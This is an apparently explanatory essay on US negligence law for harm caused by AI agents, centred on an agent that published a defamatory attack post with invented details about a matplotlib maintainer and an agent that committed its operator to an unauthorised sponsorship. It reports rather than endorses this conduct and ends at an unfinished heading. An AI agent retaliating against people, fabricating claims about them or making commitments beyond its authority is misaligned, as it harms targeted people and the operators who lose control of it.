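# Negligence liability when AI agents act beyond harmless instructions

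## What happens when an agent with a harmless task harms someone?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to plan steps toward a goal and carry them out with tools. Depending on its tools, an agent can edit files, send emails, publish web pages or agree to a purchase. The operator is the person or company that starts the agent, gives it its task and permissions, and can stop it. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken.

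An operator may give an agent a harmless task, only for the agent to do something to another person that nobody requested, such as attack them in public, flood them with messages or commit them to a deal. The operator meant no harm and may not have known what the agent was doing. US law has not settled whether such an operator has to pay. A small, unusually well documented case from February 2026 raises most of the problems.

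### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which outside changes go into the code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts on the affair, that after coding agents brought a surge of poor contributions, matplotlib's maintainers began requiring a human to stand behind any new code and be able to show that they understand the changes.

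In February an account named crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub, presenting itself as "MJ Rathbun", sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposal to change its code. The request answered an issue labelled "Good first issue" and offered a minor speed improvement, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools. Shambaugh recognised the contributor as an AI agent and closed the request, a step he considered routine.

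The agent replied in the discussion with a link to a post on its own blog, dated 11 February and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In about 1,100 words, it wrote that Shambaugh had rejected the code out of prejudice, that AI contributions threatened him, and that he wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy and had searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It presented some invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later posted an apology and kept sending code to other projects.

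Shambaugh, who calls the attack post defamatory, spent hours that same day drafting his own account. He had published it by 12 February, and in it he asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Someone did so six days after the attack. By 20 February, the security writer Bruce Schneier had linked in *Malicious AI* (2026) to Shambaugh's report of that contact.

The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator said the agent's main job was "to act as an autonomous scientific coder" by finding bugs in science-related projects, fixing them and submitting the fixes. It ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator told it to schedule reminders for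 almost everything, including checking for mentions of itself and responding to issues, and to blog often about its work, because reading a blog was easier than receiving messages. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator described giving the agent little supervision. Most messages to the agent ran to five or ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied only "you should act more professional".

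The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and Shambaugh points out that the operator never explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator's apology was conditional, and Shambaugh found it half-hearted. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The account then became inactive.

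### How far the agent acted alone

The case raises a hard negligence question only if the agent wrote the post without being told to. To check, Shambaugh used a spreadsheet method that a reader sent him to reconstruct the account's activity on GitHub. He found one continuous run of 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack post appeared eight hours into the run, and the apology also appeared during it.

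The run continued at regular intervals for two and a half days, which is good evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would not type that way for so long. It is weaker evidence of what the operator did, because a single short message in the first eight hours would have left the same pattern. Shambaugh concedes that the operator could have sent one at any point.

Other details support the same conclusion as the activity data. The research and two posts of roughly 1,000 words each came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering style and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and the usual marks of machine-written text. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

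OpenClaw agents also have a persona file called SOUL.md, a plain-text file that describes the agent's identity and how it should behave. The agent can edit this file. The version that the operator released opens by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". Later instructions include "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down", "Call things out" and one to champion free speech. Rules against being an "asshole" and leaking private information are followed by "Everything else is fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It has none of the elaborate tricks used to bypass a model's safety training, and it doesn't mention attacking anyone.

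It is unclear who wrote those lines. Some contain human-looking errors ("Your a scientific programming God!"), while others read like a model's prose. Like OpenClaw's default file, this one invites the agent to revise it, though it also asks the agent to tell its user about any changes. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line appeared, but guessed that it was after the agent spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

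Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post with no instruction, review or approval | 75% | The 59-hour run, the speed of the writing, the persona file |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and took six days to come forward |
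| A human wrote the post while posing as an agent | 5% | No attack of this kind was on record, and many supposed agents on Moltbook were people |

He divides the 75% into two cases, one where the operator wrote a combative persona file and one where the agent made its own file combative by editing it, and he thinks the truth lies somewhere between them. He is informed about the incident, but he was also its target. Nobody has a base rate for events like this, so his figures are best read as a ranking of which explanations are more likely.

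404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more cautious, saying before the operator came forward that there was no way to tell from public information whether the post came from an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. The title of the incident's entry in AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) still says the agent "allegedly" published the post.

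Much of the later evidence comes from the operator, whose identity nobody has confirmed. The persona file could be incomplete or made up. The agent also published a copy on a blog, and it matches except that the last several lines are missing, but the operator could also post to that blog. The only public logs of the agent's activity are from GitHub. The agent's own statements help little. It commented that its operator's advice to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself.

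One sentence of the operator's statement, read literally, is an admission. The operator denies ordering the attack, then writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", then denies reviewing the post. The operator very probably left out a "not", since the sentence makes no sense there otherwise. A claimant's lawyer would still ask about it early.

The exact scenario matters a good deal for a lawsuit, though Shambaugh thinks it matters little otherwise because personalised harassment is now easy whichever way it happened. If the operator ordered or wrote the post, then a person deliberately published an attack on another person, which the law has dealt with for centuries. Carelessness becomes the main claim only if the agent acted on its own. In that case, whether the combative lines came from the operator or from the agent's edits affects what the operator could have foreseen.

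### The Davos sponsorship

An agent can also harm its own operator. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small startup in San Francisco, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, describes how the agent worked while he slept, searching the internet for people connected to the event, texting them and trying to negotiate a slot or, failing that, a coffee with people he wanted to meet. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland it succeeded, but in doing so it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

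Heyneman could not pay. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros just to attend. According to the story, the agreement went against his original instructions. The story paraphrases those instructions without quoting them, so it is hard to judge how plainly he had ruled out spending money.

The loss fell mostly on Heyneman, who had set the agent running, so no stranger was injured, unlike in Shambaugh's case. The organisers lost at most a sponsorship they had briefly expected. Whether the agent's promise bound Heyneman depends on contract law and the law on who may make commitments for someone else. Any negligence claim would more naturally be Heyneman's against the company that built the tool.

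### The parties

Each case has an operator: an anonymous person for MJ Rathbun, and Heyneman for the Davos agent.

"Developer" can mean the company that trains the language model or the one that builds the agent software around it, and these are often different companies. MJ Rathbun ran on several companies' models and on OpenClaw, open-source agent software that anyone can download, change and run. Shambaugh stresses that no central company can switch such agents off. Heyneman used Tasklet, a product of the San Francisco startup Shortwave. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, recommends letting an agent draft emails but not send them without a check.

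A host is the website or service where the agent's words appear. In the Rathbun case, GitHub hosted both the argument over the code and the agent's blog, which was on GitHub's web hosting service, github.io. The victim is whoever is harmed, and becomes the claimant (in US courts, the plaintiff) by suing.

The agent itself is not a party. It has no legal personality and no money, so nobody can usefully sue it.

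In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among these people by finding the step at which the agent went beyond the job the human had authorised. The main evidence would be the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool use and approvals. In the Davos case, Yao would look first at whether Tasklet had spending caps or a confirmation step. If it had neither, the developer or provider may be liable, and Heyneman's fault would count if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay. In the Rathbun case, Yao would decide the operator's liability by asking how far they had knowingly let the agent act on its own, and whether they had disregarded signs of trouble. The developer or deployer (the party that puts the system into service) may bear primary liability if the software let an agent publish damaging claims without review.

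That scheme fits Tasklet better than OpenClaw. Heyneman was a customer using a company's product. The person behind MJ Rathbun installed free software, gave it accounts and a schedule, chose the models and told it not to ask before replying. That person was both user and deployer, and there may be no company that had much control over what happened.

A claimant must first find the operator, which can be difficult. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no proof of identity, and Shambaugh considers it impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent runs on. A US claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website to hand over account details, but these may not identify the operator if they are false.

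### What a negligence claimant must prove

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue and obtain a remedy, usually money. The state prosecutes crimes to punish, while the victim of a tort sues for compensation. The duty in a tort case comes from the law itself, so Shambaugh can bring a claim without having had an agreement with the operator. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, so the answer can vary by state. Courts often consult the Restatements, summaries of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, but they need not follow them.

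Some torts, such as deliberately hitting someone, require intent. The law imposes strict liability for a few activities and some defective products, meaning the defendant is liable without proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is for an employee's. A negligence claim against an operator rests on the operator's own carelessness in setting up, instructing or watching the agent.

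The claimant has to establish five things, and a claim that fails on any of them fails altogether.

1. **Duty.** The operator owed the claimant a legal obligation to take care. The judge decides this, usually for a whole class of situations at once.
2. **Breach.** The operator fell short of what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. This usually goes to the jury.
3. **Factual cause.** The harm would not have happened without the careless act.
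4. **Proximate cause**, also called scope of liability. The harm is closely enough tied to the carelessness for the defendant to answer for it. Someone who leaves a gate open may have to pay for the crops that the cattle trample, but probably not for a burglary that happens while the farmer is out looking for them.
5. **Harm.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that negligence law compensates. Carelessness that hurts nobody is not a tort.

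Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the operator's position would have anticipated it or the risk of it. In many states judges weigh foreseeability when deciding whether the operator owed a duty of care, and juries consider it again when deciding breach and proximate cause.

To prove factual cause, a claimant must identify the careless act. If it was the standing instruction to reply without asking, causation looks fairly strong, because reviewing drafts would probably have stopped the post. Keeping the agent running for six more days looks bad, but the post was already public, so that decision can have caused only the further harm that came from leaving the post up or from what the agent did next.

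The claimant must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. A jury that shared Shambaugh's 75% estimate would accept that the agent acted alone. US procedure would let him plead in the alternative that the operator ordered the post or carelessly let it happen. If several defendants were at fault, juries in most states assign each a percentage of the fault, and the claimant's own carelessness can reduce the award.

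Harm may be the hardest element of negligence for Shambaugh to prove. He had technical knowledge and free time, spent hours that day writing a reply, and believes it worked, at least for now. He calls the attack "ineffectual" but worries about later readers, such as an employer's chatbot that finds the post while screening a job application. He could tell a court about damage to his reputation, time and peace of mind, but not about physical injury or property damage.

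## Which harms does negligence law cover when the agent's act is social?

Most people whom an agent attacks, pesters or deceives share Shambaugh's trouble proving harm. Negligence law developed around accidents that injure people or damage property, and for those harms courts usually presume that people owe each other care. An agent that posts, messages and negotiates rarely causes physical harm. It costs people money, upsets them or damages their reputation, and courts have narrower rules for each of those losses.

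*Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) explains that plaintiffs favour negligence for harms involving AI because it is flexible and available in almost any court. That flexibility is mostly about conduct, since negligence can cover nearly any careless act but a narrower range of losses. Judges apply the limits on losses when they decide whether the operator owed a duty, so a claim can fail before a jury hears how careless the operator was.

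### Money

Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not follow from an injury to the claimant's body or property. A courier hit by a careless driver can recover lost wages because they follow from the injury. If a trucker carelessly destroys a bridge, a restaurant on the far side usually cannot recover the income it loses because customers can't reach it.

The rule against negligence claims for purely economic loss can defeat even a sympathetic claim. In the California Supreme Court's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas storage site near Los Angeles had leaked for four months, and about 15,000 people had moved out of the area. Local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when their customers left. The court assumed that their factual allegations were true and still rejected the claim unanimously. It saw no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles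 from the leak but not one 5.1 miles away, or to compensate businesses but not the suppliers and employees who lost money in turn.

The court also relied on § 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm, then a draft, under which there is no general duty to avoid causing economic loss unintentionally. Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* (2016) gives two main reasons for limiting liability. Financial losses spread from person to person in a way that physical damage usually does not, so a small mistake could bring unlimited claims. Most financial losses also arise from deals, where the parties can divide the risk by contract or buy insurance.

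Farnsworth, who led the drafting of that Restatement, reads § 1 as requiring a claimant to find a specific ground for a duty, but not as a presumption against liability. He thinks a court should approach a new kind of case with an open mind. An agent that picks out one stranger and cheats them is arguably such a case, with a single victim who never had a chance to bargain with the operator. This would be harder to argue in California, where the court called recovery for pure economic loss "the exception, not the rule".

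One established exception is a special relationship, which in California means that the defendant mishandled a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. A notary who carelessly prepared a will had to compensate the woman who should have inherited, although she was not the notary's client. An operator who agrees with a company to have an agent file an applicant's paperwork might owe that applicant a similar duty. Another exception lets clients sue lawyers, accountants and other professionals for careless work, and delegating the work to an agent should make no difference.

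The exception most relevant to agents is negligent misrepresentation. It applies when the defendant invites someone to rely on a statement that is wrong through carelessness, and that person reasonably relies on it. An accountant who prepares an audit for a firm's prospective investors can be liable to them for careless errors in it. The statement must go to a limited audience for a limited purpose, so a newspaper that misprints a share price is not liable to its readers. An operator whose agent quotes a wrong figure to one customer may therefore face more liability than one whose agent publishes the same figure to the world. Farnsworth admits that this looks perverse, but defends it because someone speaking to a few people can estimate the possible losses in advance.

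These limits do not apply to deliberate fraud, but an operator who gave an agent an innocent task did not intend to defraud anyone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a user who tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent then cheats someone out of money. Under the usual rules, a developer who had failed to test the model for this would owe the victim no duty. Ramakrishnan compares this to a stock trader whose escaped parrot chatters about the markets. The trader owes nothing to a listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice, and current doctrine does not distinguish the two cases.

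New York's highest court has partly closed this gap for human employees. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), it allowed a negligent-supervision claim to proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, who lost only money. The court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was a particular risk. Ramakrishnan uses the case to support a duty on developers. The case may fit operators at least as well, because they supervise the agent, but a claimant would have to persuade a court to treat software like an employee.

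### Feelings

American courts do not recognise a general duty to avoid upsetting people. In 1939 a federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that people could not act with reasonable freedom if they were liable every time they carelessly upset a neighbour. In *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic* (2011), the D.C. Court of Appeals traced this reluctance to three concerns: people might fake or exaggerate distress, distress is hard to prove or disprove, and one careless act could upset an unlimited number of people. Medicine has weakened the first two concerns, but the concern about unlimited liability remains.

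Courts once required a physical impact, however slight, before they would compensate emotional distress. One court counted gauze left inside a patient as an impact. Many courts later asked whether the defendant had put the claimant in physical danger. Terry Hedgepeth had not been in physical danger, but a clinic had wrongly told him that he was HIV positive, and he had evidence that he became severely depressed before another clinic corrected the mistake five years later. The court let his claim proceed because a doctor who tests a patient for HIV takes on a task in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress.

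The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm contains similar rules, and Rabin (2009) notes that they were new to the Restatement. Under § 47, a careless person is liable for serious emotional harm to someone in two situations:

- The conduct put that person in immediate danger of bodily harm, and the distress came from the danger.
- The conduct was part of an activity, undertaking or relationship of a kind in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm.

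Under § 48, someone who carelessly causes serious bodily injury is also liable for the serious distress of a close family member who sees it happen. Oregon's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Philibert v. Kluser* (2016) to avoid exposing defendants to potentially unlimited liability.

An agent's target will rarely fit either section. The Rathbun post put Shambaugh in no immediate physical danger, and he had no prior relationship with its operator. The D.C. court wrote that people dealing at arm's length owe each other a minimal duty, if any. Even a customer's relationship with a business may be too distant. Ramakrishnan cites a New Jersey decision holding that a restaurant owed no duty to protect vegetarians from the distress of learning they had eaten meat.

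An operator who offers a sensitive service may be liable for distress even without another injury. Iowa courts allowed claims over the careless delivery of telegrams announcing a relative's death, and a company that uses an agent to send test results or bereavement notices offers a similar service. Distress can also increase an award when the claimant proves another injury. Intentional infliction of emotional distress is a separate tort, which requires outrageous conduct and either intent or recklessness. An operator who reads an agent's abusive messages and lets it continue may be reckless, while one who never reads them is more likely to be only negligent.

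### Reputation

Defamation is the tort for false statements that damage someone's reputation. It has its own fault rules, privileges for some kinds of statement, and often a short time limit for suing. Courts worry that claimants could avoid all of these by suing for negligence instead.

The Constitution is a further obstacle. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because readers could not reasonably take the parody as fact, but awarded him damages for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure who sues over the distress a publication caused must, as in a libel suit, prove a false statement of fact and "actual malice", meaning that the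 publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

*Hustler* concerned a deliberate attack on a public figure, so it does not directly settle a private person's negligence claim. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning more widely. In the Second Circuit case *Dongguk University v. Yale University* (2013), Dongguk, a South Korean university, had hired a professor with a forged Yale doctorate. Weeks later, Yale mistakenly confirmed that the degree was real. When the forgery became a scandal, Yale wrongly denied having sent the confirmation. Dongguk sued for defamation and negligence and lost both claims. The negligence claim failed partly because Dongguk had conceded that it was a public figure and could not show actual malice by the Yale lawyer who made one of the careless statements.

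Courts disagree about how to handle negligence claims for harm to reputation. Kern (2014), in *Reputational Injury Without a Reputational Attack*, finds four approaches. Some courts dismiss the claim as defamation under another name, and others dismiss it because the claimant suffered no physical injury. Some let it proceed as ordinary negligence, and some let it proceed subject to defamation's restrictions. *Negligent Injury to Reputation*, a student note, criticises courts for seldom explaining why defamation takes priority.

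Kern would have defamation law presumptively displace negligence when the harm came from a communication, and would let the negligence claim stand otherwise, as when a bank carelessly issues credit to a thief in someone else's name. An operator whose agent opens accounts under a stranger's name might face such a claim. The Rathbun post was plainly a communication, so Shambaugh's stronger claim is defamation. Carelessness about the truth can be enough for that claim if he is a private figure, though he would have to show that the operator counts as a publisher.

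He would also have difficulty suing in negligence over the operator's failure to take the post down. *You Can't Unring the Bell* (2025), an article in a defence lawyers' journal, describes a department that mistakenly posts about a blameless citizen, then apologises and removes the post, but the post keeps resurfacing for five years. Under the single-publication rule, one defamation claim covers all the harm from the initial publication, and the article concludes that the citizen has no negligence claim for the harm from the post resurfacing.

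Two privacy torts are closely related to defamation. False light covers false statements that would distress a reasonable person, even if they do not damage the victim's reputation. Some states do not recognise it. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* that courts should generally treat false light like defamation. Public disclosure of private facts covers true information, such as someone's medical history. Volokh thinks victims should generally not be able to sue for negligence over such disclosures, because the tort usually requires intentional behaviour. His reasoning about AI companies applies equally to operators.

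### Proposals for a wider duty

Some of the most detailed work on AI agents and negligence leaves these harms aside. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) considers only personal injury, with examples such as an agent that turns on a stove while the resident sleeps. Abungu explains that the law has long given special protection to life, bodily integrity and mental well-being. But courts protect mental well-being much less than the other two when there is no physical injury or danger.

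Abungu mainly proposes that judges find a duty more readily by treating broad categories of injury from agents as foreseeable. That could help the burned resident, but it would do little for Shambaugh or for a victim of fraud, because courts often deny a duty for harms like theirs even when the harm was plainly foreseeable. In a 1992 case about a careless audit, the California Supreme Court accepted that investors' losses were "certainly" foreseeable and still held that the auditor owed them no general duty of care.

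Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes" and proposes a new duty to fill them. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human committed them. The duty is deliberately narrow. A general duty to avoid causing severe distress could make a developer liable for retiring a model that users had become attached to, and a general duty to avoid enabling fraud could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit over what a student later did.

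The case for this duty is weaker against operators. Ramakrishnan argues partly from the safety promises that leading developers have made to governments, and a hobbyist running OpenClaw has made none. Another argument is that developers create the agent's disposition to misbehave. An operator who writes a combative persona file contributes to that disposition, but did not train the model. But an operator has more control than a programming teacher, because the operator can read what the agent is doing and stop it. Ramakrishnan allows that others in the supply chain might owe similar but more limited duties. The constitutional limits on defamation would still restrict any such duty when the agent caused harm by speaking.

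### Six agent acts

The table assumes that the operator was careless and did not intend the harm.

| What the agent does | Main harm | Is a negligence claim open? | More promising claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an attack on someone | Reputation, distress | Closed in many courts | Defamation |
| Floods strangers with messages | Time, annoyance | Closed unless it damages property | Statutes on unwanted calls, texts and email |
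| Sends an employer a false report | Reputation, lost job | Mostly closed to the worker | Defamation |
| Agrees to an unauthorised contract | Money | Mostly closed, except for negligent misrepresentation | Contract and agency law |
| Leaks private data | Money, distress | Open in some states if the operator held the data | Negligence or a data-protection statute |
| Harasses someone who then self-harms | Bodily injury or death | Open, but causation is difficult | Negligence |

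Spam is hard to fit into tort law because each recipient loses so little. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim of trespass to its computers because the emails had not damaged or impaired them. Ramakrishnan sees the same gap when an agent repeatedly enters someone's database and the owner has to pay for an investigation. If an agent's messages crashed a server, the server's owner would have a better argument that the agent had damaged property.

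A false report can harm both the worker and the employer who receives it. The worker's claim is about reputation, so most courts would probably handle it under defamation law. In Farnsworth's example, a consultant wrongly tells a town that a builder's work is substandard. The builder has to pay to redo it and cannot sue the consultant in tort, because the report was for the town's benefit. An employer who asked the operator for the report and relied on it might have a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Courts disagree about liability for careless testing, one of the contexts Kern examines, so a worker whom an agent wrongly failed in a screening test might have a stronger claim in some states.

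Contract law mostly governs unauthorised contracts. Farnsworth would exclude tort claims even when negotiations collapse before a contract is formed, so the Davos organisers could not easily have sued Heyneman for negligence over the sponsorship. Negligent misrepresentation is more useful to a customer who relies on wrong information from a company's chatbot, as in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

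When an agent leaks personal data, it matters where the agent got it. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to protect the personal data it had collected from its employees, even though the employees claimed only financial loss. The California Supreme Court expressly left open how its own rule applies in cyberspace. An operator who gives an agent access to customer records is in a similar position to the employer in *Dittman*. The case helps someone like Shambaugh much less, because the agent found Shambaugh's personal information on the open internet.

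Of the six cases, only self-harm involves an injury that negligence law has always covered. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with negligence claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The boy was the company's user, whereas an operator would have no such relationship with a stranger its agent harassed. The First Amendment may protect some speech that leads to physical injury. Volokh points to a Ninth Circuit decision rejecting claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly misidentified deadly species. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, so a victim's family would have to show that the operator should have foreseen it.

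## What does "foreseeable" mean to a court, and how exactly must the harm be foreseen?

A careless person is liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The test therefore does not depend on what MJ Rathbun's operator actually expected, although anything the operator did know would count against them.

The requirement goes back at least to the English judge Baron Pollock, who wrote in 1850 that nobody should be liable for consequences that no reasonable person would expect. The tort scholar Owen (2009) gives a moral reason for it. He argues that an action cannot meaningfully be wrong if the person could not have contemplated that it might do the harm.

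That reason is easier to accept than to apply, because the outcome depends on how closely the prediction has to match what happened. Nobody could have predicted the post about Shambaugh sentence by sentence, but almost anybody could have predicted that software posting to the internet without supervision would eventually post something it shouldn't.

### Who decides, and about what

Courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause, but they ask a different question each time. At the duty stage, the judge in Shambaugh's case would ask whether people who run agents that can publish should owe a duty of care to the people those agents write about.

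If the answer is yes, the jury then considers breach. It looks at the whole range of harm that the conduct threatened, without hindsight. Abungu repeats an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They owe very different damages, but they were equally careless because each exposed other people to the same dangers.

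At the proximate cause stage, the jury asks whether the harm that actually occurred was the kind that made the conduct risky. An operator can therefore lose on breach, because an unsupervised agent might leak data, spam people or libel them, and still win on proximate cause if the agent caused a different kind of harm.

In practice the stages overlap. In the Texas case *UDR Texas Properties v. Petrie* (2017), a visitor to an apartment complex sued the owner after being assaulted and robbed. The trial judge held a two-day hearing with rival experts before ruling that the owner owed no duty. Justice Don Willett of the Texas Supreme Court agreed that the claim failed, but worried that judges were using the duty question to decide matters that usually belong to the jury.

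Who decides whether harm was foreseeable may have consequences outside the courtroom. *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test* (Edwards, 2024) used regressions to estimate the effects of changes in how states handle foreseeability. The stage at which a state considered it made little difference, but accidental deaths and infant mortality rose where judges decided it. Regressions of this type account for lasting differences between states, but they cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

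### Palsgraf

The dispute about which stage foreseeability belongs to began with an accident on a New York railway platform. Helen Palsgraf had bought a ticket and was waiting for her train. As another train pulled out, two guards helped a man jump aboard and knocked a package from his arms. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and full of fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked down scales at the other end of the platform, which hit Palsgraf.

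In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo accepted that the guards might have wronged the man with the package, but held that they had not wronged Palsgraf, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." A claimant has to show that the defendant was careless toward her, not just toward someone else.

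Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to the world at large not to endanger others unreasonably. Once a person breaks that duty, anyone hurt as a result can sue, but proximate cause limits liability. Andrews admitted that this limit was a matter of "practical politics". He thought a court should consider how directly the act led to the injury, how many other causes intervened, how far apart the act and the injury were in time and space, and what a prudent person would have foreseen.

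He also asked what was foreseeable once the parcel had exploded. Nobody would expect a dropped parcel to hurt someone 25 or 30 feet away, but given the explosion, an injury at that distance was easy to predict.

An operator might compare an agent with a coding task to the parcel, since neither looks dangerous from the outside, but the comparison is imperfect. The guards had no chance to learn what was in the parcel, while the operator chose the agent's tools and could read its persona file. Shambaugh was also much closer to the danger than Palsgraf was, because the operator had sent the agent to deal with open-source projects and Shambaugh was the maintainer who dealt with it. Cardozo's rule would help the operator more against a remote claimant, such as a stranger with Shambaugh's name whom angry readers harassed by mistake.

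Andrews's approach favours Shambaugh more strongly. Once an agent publishes a long attack on a named person, it is easy to foresee who will be harmed.

### Foreseeability and duty in the states

Cardozo's view that foreseeability helps define duty became the usual American position. Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction and found that foreseeability was nearly always part of duty and often its most important factor. But Abungu reports that courts divided about equally among four questions: whether the harm was foreseeable, whether harm to this claimant was foreseeable, whether the risk was foreseeable, and whether things were foreseeable in some general sense.

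The courts also varied in how much detail they considered. Most examined the facts of the particular injury. Others asked whether the conduct created a class of risk that included the injury, which often led them back to the particular facts. Only a handful consistently asked whether a general range of harm was foreseeable and left the specific injury for proximate cause. Abungu finds that little has changed since 2011.

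The American Law Institute tried to move the law toward Andrews. Under § 7 of its Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm, adopted in 2010, people ordinarily have a duty of reasonable care whenever their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A judge can make an exception for a class of cases, but must give a reason of principle or policy, and foreseeability does not qualify. The jury considers it later. Steenson (2023), in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, traces how the states responded:

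| What the judge asks about foreseeability at the duty stage | States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska, New Mexico, Wisconsin | *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Iowa, 2009): a storm blew part of a trampoline onto a road |
| Whether the conduct created a general "zone of risk" | Florida | *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992): a worker's trenching machine hit a buried electric cable |
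| Whether the broad type of claimant and the broad type of harm were foreseeable | Indiana | *Goodwin v. Yeakle's Sports Bar* (2016): one customer shot others in a bar |
| Whether the specific danger was reasonable to expect, with close cases left to the jury | Minnesota | *Montemayor v. Sebright Products* (2017): a colleague started a machine while a worker was inside it |
| How foreseeability weighs against other policy factors | California, Texas | *Kesner v. Superior Court* (California, 2016): workers carried asbestos home on their clothes |

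Wisconsin had followed Andrews before the new Restatement existed. Delaware and Kansas joined Indiana in refusing to adopt § 7.

In the Iowa case, a couple had taken their trampoline apart and left it in their yard, about 38 feet from the road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and lost control of his car. The lower courts thought the accident too unlikely to support a claim. The Iowa Supreme Court took foreseeability out of the duty question, found no policy reason to excuse people who leave objects near roads, and sent the case back for trial.

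A court that stops using foreseeability to decide duty may still consider it indirectly. Arizona removed foreseeability from duty in 2007, but its supreme court later rejected a presumption that everyone owes a duty and required a special relationship or a public policy instead. In *Dinsmoor v. City of Phoenix* (2021), a student shot another student away from school. The court examined whether the danger had arisen while the students were still in the school district's care, and held that the district owed the victim no duty. Steenson regards this inquiry as a form of foreseeability analysis.

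New Mexico has been more consistent. Its supreme court tells judges to imagine what twelve citizens from different backgrounds might conclude before deciding that a harm was unforeseeable. In *Morris v. Giant Four Corners* (2021), it held that petrol stations owe other road users a duty not to sell fuel to drivers they know or should know are drunk. The court recognised that some stations have no attendant watching the pumps, but treated that as a question of breach for the jury. An operator could similarly argue that nobody was watching the agent, but in New Mexico that would not normally defeat the duty.

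These reforms help the victims of agents less than they seem to, because the duty in § 7 applies only to physical harm. An Iowa judge could apply it when a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian, but it creates no duty to protect a stranger's reputation or finances. Shambaugh would still have to overcome the limits on liability for those harms before the more generous foreseeability rule could help him.

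### The type of harm, its manner and its extent

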